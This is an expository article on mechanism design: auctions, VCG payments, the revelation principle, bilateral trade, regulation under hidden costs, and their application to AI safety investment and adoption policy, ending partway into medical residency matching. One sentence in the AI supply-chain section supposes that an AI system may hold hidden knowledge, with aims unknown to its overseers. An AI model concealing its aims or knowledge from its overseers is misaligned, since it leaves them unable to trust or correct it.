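# Mechanism design: changing institutions by changing incentives, and its use in AI governance

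## The basic theory: private information, rules and truthful reports

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to choose rules. In most economic theory, the theorist takes an institution, such as a market or a tax, as given and works out what people will do under it. A mechanism designer instead starts with a desired result and looks for rules under which people who pursue their own interests will produce it. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls this the "engineering" side of economic theory.

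The designer lacks information that the participants have. A government that knew how much each citizen valued a new road could order the right road, and an auctioneer who knew which buyer valued a painting most could give it to that buyer. Normally neither knows, and the people who do know have reasons to misreport. Citizens who expect to be taxed in proportion to the value they report will understate it, and a keen buyer will pretend to be less interested. Economists call what a participant knows and the designer does not *private information*, or the participant's *type*. It may be a taste, a cost, or the quality of a product that outsiders cannot inspect. Good rules have to draw out this information as they operate, even though participants may lie.

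### Origins

Mechanism design grew out of a debate over socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planners could match the performance of markets and even correct their failures. Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. In 1945 Hayek added that economic institutions serve to communicate information scattered among many people, and that economists should compare institutions by how well they do this. According to Maskin, the economist Leonid Hurwicz was somewhat frustrated by the debate because both sides had left critical terms undefined and lacked the mathematics to prove much. Hurwicz supplied definitions in papers of 1960 and 1972. In the 1972 paper he also asked why anyone would communicate honestly, which Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, calls the pivotal moment.

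William Vickrey had already approached the problem differently. Lerner had suggested that a state agency could repair imperfect markets by "counterspeculation", but had not explained how. Vickrey's 1961 paper, *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, examined whether the idea had any substance, and became famous for its analysis of auctions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020) credits Vickrey and John Harsanyi with extending John Nash's game theory so that economists could study auctions in which each bidder has private information. In the two decades after Vickrey's paper, other economists applied his payments to public projects and proved hard limits on what voting and bargaining can achieve. Vickrey shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1996, and Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared it in 2007.

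### Rules, outcomes and equilibrium

A small example from Maskin introduces most of the vocabulary. An energy authority must choose one source of energy for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety, and how they rank the options depends on whether they give more weight to the present (state 1) or the future (state 2). Alice and Bob both know which state holds, but the authority doesn't.

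| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a source that both consumers rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. A rule like this, which assigns a desired outcome to every possible state, is a *social choice function*.

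The authority cannot learn the state just by asking the consumers. Suppose it asks each of them to name the state, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always answers "state 1". The authority learns nothing about the state from their answers and tosses the coin every time.

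It does better with the following game, in which Alice picks a row and Bob, at the same moment, picks a column.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1 Bob should choose Left because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Left is his *dominant strategy*, a choice at least as good as any other whatever the other participants do. Alice has no dominant strategy in state 1, but she can predict that Bob will choose Left, and she then prefers Top (oil) to Bottom (nuclear). Top and Left form a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The outcome is oil. In state 2 only Alice has a dominant strategy, which is Bottom, and Bob's best reply is Right, so the outcome is gas. The authority gets the outcome it wanted in both states without knowing the state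 in advance.

The table is a *mechanism*. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) defines a mechanism as the moves open to each participant, together with an outcome function that assigns a physical result to every combination of moves. It does not include people's feelings about the results. A legislature can change the moves and the results directly, but it can change what people gain from their conduct only through them.

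Hurwicz warned that the definition lists only the legal moves. Real participants can also cheat, and an equilibrium among legal moves does not protect against illegal ones. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones, and somebody has to make them so, which raises the old problem of who will guard the guards. Hurwicz thought the chain of guards need not be endless. Voters can remove an official who tolerates corruption, and three guards can watch one another in a circle.

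### Honesty, participation and hidden effort

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by reporting truthfully, or by acting as the designer intends, when the others do so too. Myerson gives a numerical example of a fair-looking rule that fails this test. A seller owns an object worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the only possible buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between the two reports.

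If the buyer is honest, a seller whose value is $0 earns more by lying. An honest seller gets $50 half the time and $10 half the time, an average of $30. A seller who pretends the value is $80 sells only to the keen buyer, which happens half the time, but at $90, for an average of $45.

The mediator can repair the plan by removing the gain from lying. When just one trader is eager to deal, the mediator lets the sale go ahead with probability 5/6 and leaves the eager trader a margin of $20 instead of $10. An honest seller with value $0 expects ½ × 5/6 × 20 + ½ × 50, or $33.33. If the same seller lies, the expected gain is ½ × 5/6 × 80, which is also $33.33, so honesty is a best reply. The margin cannot go above $20, because a buyer who values the object at $20 would refuse a higher price. This limit comes from the *participation constraint*, which requires that taking part leave no one worse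 off than staying out. By design, the repaired plan still blocks a mutually beneficial sale one time in twelve, but Myerson proves that no plan for these two traders can do better.

The designer may also need to influence conduct that nobody can observe, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Myerson's example is a project that costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. A careful manager succeeds half the time. A careless one succeeds a quarter of the time but gains private benefits worth 30. Because care raises the chance of success by only 25 percentage points, the manager will take care only if success pays at least 120 more than failure. A manager with nothing to forfeit must get all of that as a bonus, which costs 60 on average. The project's average profit is only 20, so the investors lose 40 on average even if the manager is careful. They break even only if the manager can put up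 40 of personal assets, which are forfeited if the project fails.

### The second-price auction

Vickrey's best-known rule takes one line. Everyone submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 7 and 4, and each bids that value. The bidder with value 10 wins, pays the second-highest bid, 7, and comes out 3 ahead. No other bid would leave that bidder better off. A bid of 8 or 50 would still win at a price of 7, and a bid of 6 would lose the auction and forgo the gain of 3. The bidder with value 7 gets nothing and would still get nothing with any other bid below 10. A bid of 11 would win at a price of 10, for a loss of 3. The bidder with value 4 would lose 6 by doing the same.

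The argument holds for any numbers, whether or not the other bidders are honest. A winner pays the highest rival bid, *m*, regardless of their own bid, so a bidder wants to win when the item is worth more than *m* to them and lose when it is worth less. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to them achieves both. Bidding less can make them miss a profitable purchase and bidding more can make them buy at a loss, but neither can leave them better off. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, and when everyone bids this way, the item goes to the person who values it most.

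When the winner pays the winning bid instead, bidders have to guess what their rivals will bid. Vickrey analyzed the case of *N* bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true value, so with three bidders everyone bids a third below their value. The seller receives the same average price under either rule in this case. But if bidders' values are not all spread the same way, or bidders misjudge their rivals, the pay-your-bid auction can give the item to someone other than the bidder who values it most. Vickrey also counted the saved effort as a gain, since nobody needs to study the competition under the second-price rule. Charging the third-highest bid would remove the incentive to bid truthfully. The bidder with value 7 would gain by winning at a price of 4, and so would bid above 7 for the chance.

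Vickrey listed several weaknesses in the auction. If the bidders with values 10 and 7 collude, and the one with value 7 bids nothing, the price drops to 4. A seller can plant a false bid just under the top one. An official who runs the sale can take a bribe to discard the second-highest bid. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold all the bids until the close, and that the winner see the bid that set the price. The rule is older than the theory. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces it to nineteenth-century stamp sales.

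### Charging each person for the loss to others

The winner pays 7 because that is the loss the winner's presence causes. Without the winner, the item would have gone to a bidder who values it at 7 and who now gets nothing. The losing bidders pay zero because their absence would have made no difference to anyone else.

The same principle works for decisions that affect many people. In the 1950s Paul Samuelson pointed out that people who must pay for a public good in proportion to their stated willingness to pay will understate it and free-ride. Samuelson conjectured, as Hurwicz recounts, that any decentralised scheme would have this flaw. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, and Theodore Groves, in 1973, found schemes in which truthful reporting is in each person's interest. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and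 Quadratic Voting*, trace these schemes back to Vickrey's paper, and the general rule is called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, or VCG.

Write *v*ᵢ(*x*) for the value in money that participant *i* reports for outcome *x*. The designer picks *x*\*, the outcome with the highest total reported value. Participant *i* then pays

$$p_i=\max_{x}\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x^{*})$$

The left-hand sum is the most that the others could have had if *i* did not count, and the right-hand sum is what they actually get. After making this payment, *i* is left with *i*'s true value for *x*\* plus everyone else's reported value for it, minus an amount that *i*'s report cannot affect. So *i* wants the designer to maximise the sum of *i*'s true value and the others' reported values. A truthful report makes the designer do this, so honesty is again a dominant strategy.

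For example, a village is deciding whether to build a footbridge that would cost 90. Dora, Emil and Faye would each owe 30 if the village builds it. They value the bridge at 70, 20 and 15, respectively.

| | Value | Net of the 30 share | The other two's net total | VCG charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 70 | +40 | −25 | 25 |
| Emil | 20 | −10 | +25 | 0 |
| Faye | 15 | −15 | +30 | 0 |

The net values add up to +15, so the village builds the bridge. Without Dora, the other two would have rejected it and avoided a combined loss of 25, so Dora pays 25 on top of her share and still gains 15. Emil would rather have no bridge, but to stop it he would have to report a net value below −25. He would then pay 25 for the benefit the others lost, just to avoid a loss of 10.

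The example also shows the drawbacks of a scheme that induces honest reports. The village collects 115 for a bridge that costs 90, and it cannot return the extra 25 to the three in any way that depends on their reports without disturbing the incentive to report truthfully. Clarke noted that contributions under the scheme always equal or exceed the cost. Emil and Faye end up worse off than with no bridge, so the participation constraint fails, and the scheme needs a body with the power to tax. The scheme is also open to collusion. If Emil and Faye both report a net value of −100, the village drops the project and neither owes anything, because each one's report alone would have been enough to block it.

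In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell also objects that people may have to pay when the government produces nothing. This happens if Dora's value is lowered to 50. The net values then add up to −5, so the bridge isn't built, yet Emil owes 5 and Faye owes 10, because if either were absent, the remaining two would have built it. For large populations, Fryxell proposes a modified version in which nobody pays unless something is built.

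### The revelation principle

A mechanism can have any number of rounds and any kind of message, so a designer cannot check every possible one. The *revelation principle* makes that unnecessary. If participants reach an outcome in equilibrium under any mechanism, they can also reach it under a direct mechanism, in which each participant only reports their type and honesty is an equilibrium.

The proof starts with any equilibrium of any mechanism, in which each participant follows a strategy, perhaps a deceptive one, that depends on their type. The new mechanism adds a mediator. Each participant privately reports a type to the mediator, who then does on their behalf what that type would have done in the old equilibrium. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as before. Honesty is also an equilibrium, because if someone could gain by reporting a false type, they could have gained in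 the old mechanism by acting as that type would have, and the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

The pay-your-bid auction illustrates the revelation principle. With three bidders in Vickrey's evenly spread case, everyone bids two-thirds of their true value. The auctioneer could instead ask bidders for their values and bid two-thirds of the reported value for each of them. Reporting honestly is then a best reply when the others do the same, and the same person wins at the same price. The principle also applies when a regulator offers a firm a menu of contracts, because the firm's choice amounts to reporting its type.

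The revelation principle is mainly used to prove that a goal can't be reached. If no truthful direct mechanism reaches it, no other bargaining procedure or bidding format will either. Myerson could therefore show that when an item is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, every procedure loses a good sale at least one time in twelve.

The principle guarantees only that honesty is *an* equilibrium, and there may be others that are much worse. Even in a second-price auction, suppose the bidder with value 4 bids 12 and the other two bid zero. Neither of them can gain by changing their bid alone, since winning would now cost 12, so the person who values the item least gets it for nothing. This equilibrium seems fragile because honest bidding would never have hurt the other two, but mechanisms without dominant strategies lack that safeguard. Myerson's original split-the-difference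 plan has three equilibria. In one, the seller always claims the high value, and in another, the buyer always claims the low one. In the third, each eager trader lies with probability 0.6, and a sale takes place only 36% of the time, although it would benefit both sides 75% of the time.

Maskin asked when a designer can ensure that every equilibrium is a good one. A necessary condition is *monotonicity*. If an outcome is right in one state, and in a second state it has not fallen in anyone's ranking relative to any alternative, it must also be right in the second state. This is necessary because the moves that produced the outcome in equilibrium in the first state are still an equilibrium in the second, since nobody has gained a new reason to deviate. With three or more participants, monotonicity and one further mild condition are sufficient. Three participants are easier to handle than two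 because a lone deviator can be identified when at least two others comply.

The direct mechanism can also be impractical. It needs a mediator whom everyone trusts with their private information and who knows the old equilibrium well enough to play it for them. The reports must also be confidential. In the repaired version of Myerson's trading plan, a seller with value $0 would go back to lying if he overheard the buyer report a value of $100. A participant's "type" may also contain too much information to write down. Hurwicz points out that in some economies, such as those with pollution, no finite list of numbers per message is guaranteed to be enough to find an efficient outcome, even if every participant is truthful.

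### Choosing without payments

VCG uses payments to keep people honest, but payments aren't an option in many collective choices. For example, nobody charges voters for changing the result of an election.

Suppose nine people vote by simple plurality. Four rank the candidates A, B, C; three rank them B, A, C; and two rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes. If C's two supporters vote for B instead, B wins with five, and they prefer B to A. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved that this problem extends beyond plurality voting. If a voting rule leaves nothing to chance and at least three options can win, honest voting is a dominant strategy for every voter, whatever the voters' preferences, only if the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins.

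The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is severe because it requires a dominant strategy for all conceivable preferences. Mechanism designers get around it by relaxing part of that requirement. The energy authority's mechanism uses a Nash equilibrium instead of a dominant strategy. VCG assumes that everyone values money in the same simple way, which rules out most conceivable preferences. Under deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching applicants to places, applicants do best to report truthfully because each cares only about their own place.

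### Bargaining between two people

Even when payments make honesty the best strategy, they can require money from outside. Suppose VCG is used for a sale between one seller and one buyer. If the buyer values the object more than the seller does, the object changes hands and the buyer pays the seller's value, since that is what the seller loses. By the same logic, the seller receives the buyer's value. Both report honestly, but the seller receives more than the buyer pays, so an outsider has to cover the difference on every sale. Vickrey found this problem in 1961 with a hypothetical public agency that bought a commodity from all its producers and sold it to all its users on terms that made honesty best for each. The agency always lost money, and Vickrey doubted that running it in full could ever be justified.

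Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the problem is general. Suppose the seller's and buyer's values are independent and spread over continuous ranges that overlap. Then no incentive-compatible mechanism can produce a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more, if both traders must join willingly and there is no outside subsidy. By the revelation principle, this result covers every possible way of haggling.

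Suppose, for example, that both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Call the buyer's value minus the seller's the gap, *g*, which is also the gain from a sale. Each trader could pretend to be less keen than they are, so the mechanism must leave them enough profit that they gain nothing by pretending. Economists call that profit an *information rent*. The rents come to 1 − *g* for a sale with gap *g*, so the gains can cover them only if *g* averages at least ½ over the sales that take place. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, *g* would average only ⅓. The designer must therefore block some worthwhile sales, and blocking those with the smallest gaps loses the least. Ruling out every sale with a gap below ¼ raises the average of the rest to exactly ½, so the best mechanism allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼.

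An ordinary game achieves this. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found an equilibrium in which a seller with value *s* asks ⅔*s* + ¼ and a buyer with value *b* offers ⅔*b* + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though both could have gained from a trade.

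Under this mechanism, sales happen in 9 cases out of 32, although they would be worthwhile in 16. The lost sales are the least valuable ones, so the traders still keep about 84% of the possible gains. Recovering the rest would take an average subsidy of 1/6, which equals the average total gains from trade. A broker who controls the deal and wants to profit from it allows even fewer sales, only those where the buyer values the good at least ½ more than the seller does.

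The theorem depends on its assumptions, and Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the possible values are isolated. If the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal chances, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. This efficiency is lost if the values in between have any probability, however small. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) studies the same obstacle in negotiations that cover several things at once, such as mergers and international agreements.

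Who owns the object at the start can also matter. In Myerson's example, some sales that would have benefited both sides were bound to fail when the owner was the person who valued the object at $0 or $80. If the person who values it at $20 or $100 owns it first instead, a fixed price of $50, which either side may refuse, always leaves the object with whoever values it more.

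## Regulating a firm that knows more than its regulator

The buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model have equal power. A regulator has more power than the firm, since it writes the rules and the firm can only accept them or leave the business. But the regulator lacks the firm's information. An electricity company knows what its plants cost to run, and an AI developer knows how much work it would take to make a model safer. Both gain if the regulator believes their costs are high.

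Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, treated regulation as a problem in mechanism design. In their model, a monopolist reports its costs, and the regulator sets a price and a subsidy based on the report. The regulator aims to maximize a weighted sum of the firm's profit and consumer surplus, which is the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1986 model, the regulator can instead observe the firm's operating cost, but cannot tell whether a high cost comes from difficult conditions or slack management.

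A regulator can therefore lack two kinds of knowledge about a firm. *Hidden information*, also called private information, includes what a unit of safety work costs the firm. *Hidden action*, such as how carefully the firm does that work, causes moral hazard. The regulator in Baron and Myerson's model faces only hidden information, while the one in Laffont and Tirole's faces both.

### A menu of two contracts

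Suppose a firm does an amount *q* of safety work, which is worth 6*q* − *q*²/2 to the public, so each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. A unit costs the firm either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The regulator pays for the work and gives no weight to the firm's profit.

A regulator who knew the firm's cost would order work until another unit was worth what it cost. Another unit is worth 6 − *q*, so the regulator would order 5 units from a low-cost firm and pay its exact cost of 5, or order 4 units from a high-cost firm and pay its exact cost of 8. The public's net benefit would be 12.5 with the low-cost firm and 8 with the high-cost firm, an average of 10.25.

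If the regulator offers these two contracts without knowing the firm's cost, a low-cost firm will pretend to be a high-cost one. It breaks even on the 5-unit contract but earns 4 on the other, which pays 8 for work that costs it 4. The regulator could keep the same orders and raise the payment for 5 units to 9, which removes the gain from lying. The public's average gain would then be 8.25. The best menu does slightly better:

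| Firm's profit | 5 units for a payment of 8 | 3 units for a payment of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost 1 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Unit cost 2 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 6 − 6 = 0 |

The low-cost firm earns 3 either way, so it has no reason to lie. The high-cost firm breaks even on 3 units and would lose money on 5. The public gains 9.5 from the low-cost firm and 7.5 from the high-cost firm, or 8.5 on average.

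The low-cost firm's profit of 3 is its information rent. It could take the high-cost firm's contract, which is for 3 units, and produce each unit for 1 less than the high-cost firm can. The rent therefore grows with the amount of work the regulator orders from the high-cost firm, so the regulator orders less than the ideal 4 units from that firm. Cutting the order from 4 to 3 costs the public 0.5 if the firm's cost is high and saves 1 in rent if it is low. Cutting it again to 2 would cost 1.5 and save only 1. The low-cost firm's order stays at the ideal 5 because the high-cost firm would not want that contract.

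Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give the general rule. Let φ be the probability that the firm's cost is low, and α the weight the regulator puts on a dollar of profit compared with a dollar for consumers. The regulator should then treat a high-cost firm as if its unit cost were

$$\hat{c}_H=c_H+\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\,(1-\alpha)\,(c_H-c_L)$$

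In the example this "virtual cost" is 3, and another unit is worth 3 when *q* is 3, so the regulator orders 3 units from the high-cost firm. If the probability of low cost were ¾, the virtual cost would be 5 and the high-cost firm would produce only 1 unit. At ⅘, the regulator would order nothing from the high-cost firm. A regulator who valued profit as highly as consumers' gains would order the ideal quantities, 5 from the low-cost firm and 4 from the high-cost firm, and accept the larger rent.

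In Baron and Myerson's model, the distortion is a high price. A monopolist that reports high costs is allowed to charge more than its cost, so it sells less, and a low-cost firm has less to gain by claiming high costs. But regulators often have no money to pay firms. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, removed the payments from the model and found conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap.

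The regulator can also check the firm's report. Under the best policy in Baron and Besanko's *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984), it audits a firm that reports high costs and orders a refund if the costs turn out lower than reported. Even an unreliable audit can help. Suppose an audit identifies the firm's cost correctly three times out of four. The regulator orders the ideal 4 units from a firm that claims high costs, and pays 10 if the audit agrees and 2 if it does not. An honest high-cost firm receives 8 on average, exactly its cost. A low-cost firm that claims high costs receives 4 on average, which is also its cost, so the rent disappears. But the honest firm loses 6 when the audit is wrong, which happens a quarter of the time. Armstrong and Sappington point out that rents return when the firm dislikes risk or the possible penalties are too small.

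### Effort that the regulator cannot see

The menu works only if the regulator can measure *q*. It might be able to measure hours of testing, but not how hard the testers looked for faults. If *q* is that effort, the regulator can only reward results.

If the firm doesn't mind risk and can bear any loss, the regulator can let it keep the whole social gain from a good result and bear the whole loss from a bad one, with a fixed charge set so that the firm expects to break even. The firm then takes the level of care that is best for society. A firm that dislikes risk needs some insurance, which weakens its reason to take care. Like Myerson's manager, a firm with limited assets has too little to forfeit, so the regulator can only reward success. The regulator therefore has to leave the firm a rent and settle for less care.

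In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator can't observe how hard a firm works to cut its costs or how easily it can cut them. The regulator does best by offering a menu of contracts under which an efficient firm cuts costs as far as is worthwhile, while an inefficient firm runs at a higher cost than it should. The efficient firm has a greater advantage in meeting a demanding cost target, so softening the inefficient firm's target leaves the efficient firm less to gain by posing as inefficient.

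### Regulators who change the rules

So far the regulator has been assumed to make one offer and keep to it. In practice, regulators come back to set new terms, and by then the firm's earlier choice has revealed its cost.

Suppose the regulator in the example rewrites the contract after a year, and the firm cares equally about both years. A low-cost firm that admits its cost will earn nothing in the second year, because the regulator will pay it only 5 for 5 units. If it poses as a high-cost firm, it earns 3 in the first year and 4 in the second, when the regulator believes its claim and orders the ideal 4 units for 8. To get the low-cost firm to admit its cost in the first year, the regulator must offer it a rent of 7 that year, paying 12 for 5 units. But then a high-cost firm would "take the money and run", as Laffont and Tirole called it, by accepting the 12, spending 10 and quitting before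 the second year.

The regulator may do better to let the two kinds of firm sometimes choose the same contract, so that it learns less. The revelation principle fails here because it relies on a mediator who uses the reports only as promised. *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize organisation's summary of Tirole's work, describes a similar problem, the ratchet effect, in which a producer that expects a profitable year to bring tougher terms has a reason to work less hard.

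One remedy is a binding promise. A regulator who can make one should offer the one-year menu twice, which leaves the low-cost firm a total rent of 6 instead of 7. Such promises are hard to keep even when both sides mean well. Once a firm has chosen the 3-unit contract, both sides know that its cost is 2 and that they could both gain by moving to 4 units. If the low-cost firm expects this renegotiation, its rent goes back up to 7.

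Another remedy is to keep the regulator ignorant. Armstrong and Sappington note that consumers can benefit if the regulator is slow to detect falling costs, because the firm keeps the savings for longer and so tries harder to cut costs. Neither remedy suits a safety regulator very well, since it needs to learn of new dangers quickly and tighten its rules in response.

### Capture, and who guards the guardians

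The regulator may also come to serve the firm. Laffont and Tirole studied this with three parties: a government that wants the public to do well, an inspector who wants money, and a firm. The inspector sometimes finds proof that the firm's cost is low, and the firm wants that proof hidden. It might offer the inspector a good job later instead of an ordinary bribe.

The government can respond by rewarding the inspector for proof and by reducing what the firm gains from hiding it. Suppose that when the firm's cost is low, the inspector has an even chance of finding proof. With an honest inspector, the government would order 3.5 units from a firm that claims high costs when the inspector has no proof against it. With a corruptible inspector, the firm would pay up to its rent of 3.5 for silence. If it costs the firm 2 to deliver favours worth 1 to the inspector, the government's best response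 is to cut the order to 3.25, which cuts the rent to 3.25, and to pay the inspector half of that rent for proof. The firm is then worse off than it would be with an honest inspector. If favours cost the firm only what they are worth to the inspector, the government cuts the order to 3, as it would with no inspector, and the public gains nothing from having one.

This assumes that the inspector's proof is beyond dispute and that the government at the top is honest. Several inspectors who each see a different part of the firm's performance make capture harder, but somebody still has to appoint and pay them, which raises Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians. Besides elections and guards who watch one another, Hurwicz gave two reasons why the chain of guards can end. One is that some enforcement is mechanical, such as a car park exit that slashes the tyres of anyone who uses it without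 permission. The other is that some people, whom Hurwicz called "intervenors", sympathise with the rules and have enough power or public respect to restrain the officials below them. Hurwicz thought such people exist but might be rare. Relying on them goes beyond mechanism design, because it depends on the values of the people in charge and not on their incentives.

### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain

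An AI developer pays for its safety work, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Racing against rivals gives it a reason to hurry, and it may be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for the worst harm it might cause. The AI system itself may also have hidden knowledge. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the revelation principle to AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown.

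Firms can have bad incentives even when nothing is hidden. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a large language model that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots deal with customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider suffers no direct loss.

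The provider moves first and decides how much to invest in safety, for example by training the model on more safety data. It then bargains with each firm separately over the access fee. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use. Finally, the firms choose how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit of output is

$$c=a+\frac{b}{(k+n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the provider's safety data, *k* is the firm's own, and *b* measures how costly accidents are. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own data does. More data always reduces accidents, but by less and less.

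The provider earns a return on safety work only through higher fees. It negotiates those fees after it has paid for the work, and it gets only a share of what the work is worth to its clients. Suppose another unit of safety work costs 1 and is worth 0.3 to each of ten clients, or 3 in total. A provider that captures a quarter of that value receives 0.75, so it does not do the work. The clients would be better off paying for it jointly, but they cannot arrange this when each bargains separately with the provider. A provider with many clients may still invest so much that the clients add no safety work of their own, because its work serves all of them at once.

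Competition, however, pushes firms to invest more in safety. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Because part of its gain is their loss, it invests more than the firms would choose if they acted together to maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy finds that if there are enough firms and their products are similar enough, it also invests more than is best for profits and consumers combined, though that benchmark leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. More competition does not necessarily mean more safety, because additional rivals reduce each firm's profit and therefore how much it is willing to spend on safety.

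Each firm has a target level of safety and adds only enough to make up the provider's shortfall. A modest minimum standard for the provider may therefore shift safety work from the firms to the provider without making the final product safer. A standard for the finished product raises safety if it is above the firms' own target. Neither rule reduces total investment, whereas weak safety rules can backfire in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari. Strict rules cut profits, though, and could lead firms to give up the technology or the provider to leave the market. Fines also raise investment but cut profits, while subsidies raise both but need public money. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on.

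These results assume perfect enforcement, and that the AI model gives no firm a large enough advantage to drive out its competitors. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. The exclusion matters because the provider has a reason to invest in safety only if its clients expect to pay for accidents. A disaster that mainly harmed strangers would add little to any client's costs, so clients would pay little extra for a safer model.

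### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider larger harms and a different decision, namely when each sector of the economy switches to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. In their model, the technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether it will, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage.

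In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors that have adopted the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. On the best path, full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, it takes almost 60. Faster progress justifies slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when the future gains are large. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

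Private firms adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across its uses. AI-made disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for social media companies. Tsoy's downstream firms look more careful than these firms largely because accidents cost them money.

A tax on using the technology can correct the timing of adoption if it equals the expected damage that the firm would not bear. If the damage in a sector would be four times its output and firms would bear half of it, the tax would start at about 71% of the sector's output, using the slower-growth numbers above. A single tax rate for all sectors delays adoption in each but cannot change the order in which they adopt, so it works only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own firms. A "regulatory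 sandbox" can change that order by letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and barring the others until the technology has a long enough safe record.

Either policy requires the regulator to know roughly how much harm the technology could do in each sector, which firms may know and have reason to understate. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. They note that if early use reveals the danger, it may be worth trying the technology in a few sectors first.

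## Assigning doctors, pupils and kidneys without prices

Auctioneers and regulators can use money to get the information they need, but cities do not sell places at their public schools, and a 1984 American law forbids the sale of kidneys. American hospitals pay their junior doctors, but the salary is fixed in advance and candidates cannot bargain over it. Whoever arranges these assignments still needs to know who wants what, and can use only the rules of the assignment to get honest answers.

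### The race to hire young doctors

American hospitals began offering internships around 1900, and for decades they had more posts than there were graduates. Each hospital tried to sign up its interns slightly before its rivals did. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) traces how hiring, which had taken place at the end of medical school, moved earlier and earlier. By 1944 hospitals were making appointments two full years before the work began. They would all have preferred to wait for students' final grades, but a hospital that waited alone risked losing candidates to its rivals. One New York hospital announced in the 1920s that it would wait until April of the final year, but it soon abandoned the policy.

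In 1945 the medical schools stopped the race to hire students early by agreeing to withhold transcripts and references until a set date. They controlled information that the hospitals needed and gained nothing from early hiring. A new problem then arose over how long students could hold offers. A student with an offer from a third-choice hospital and a place on the waiting list at a second choice would delay answering, so hospitals pressed for quicker replies. Students had ten days to decide in 1945, but in 1949 the hospitals' association rejected even twelve hours as too long.

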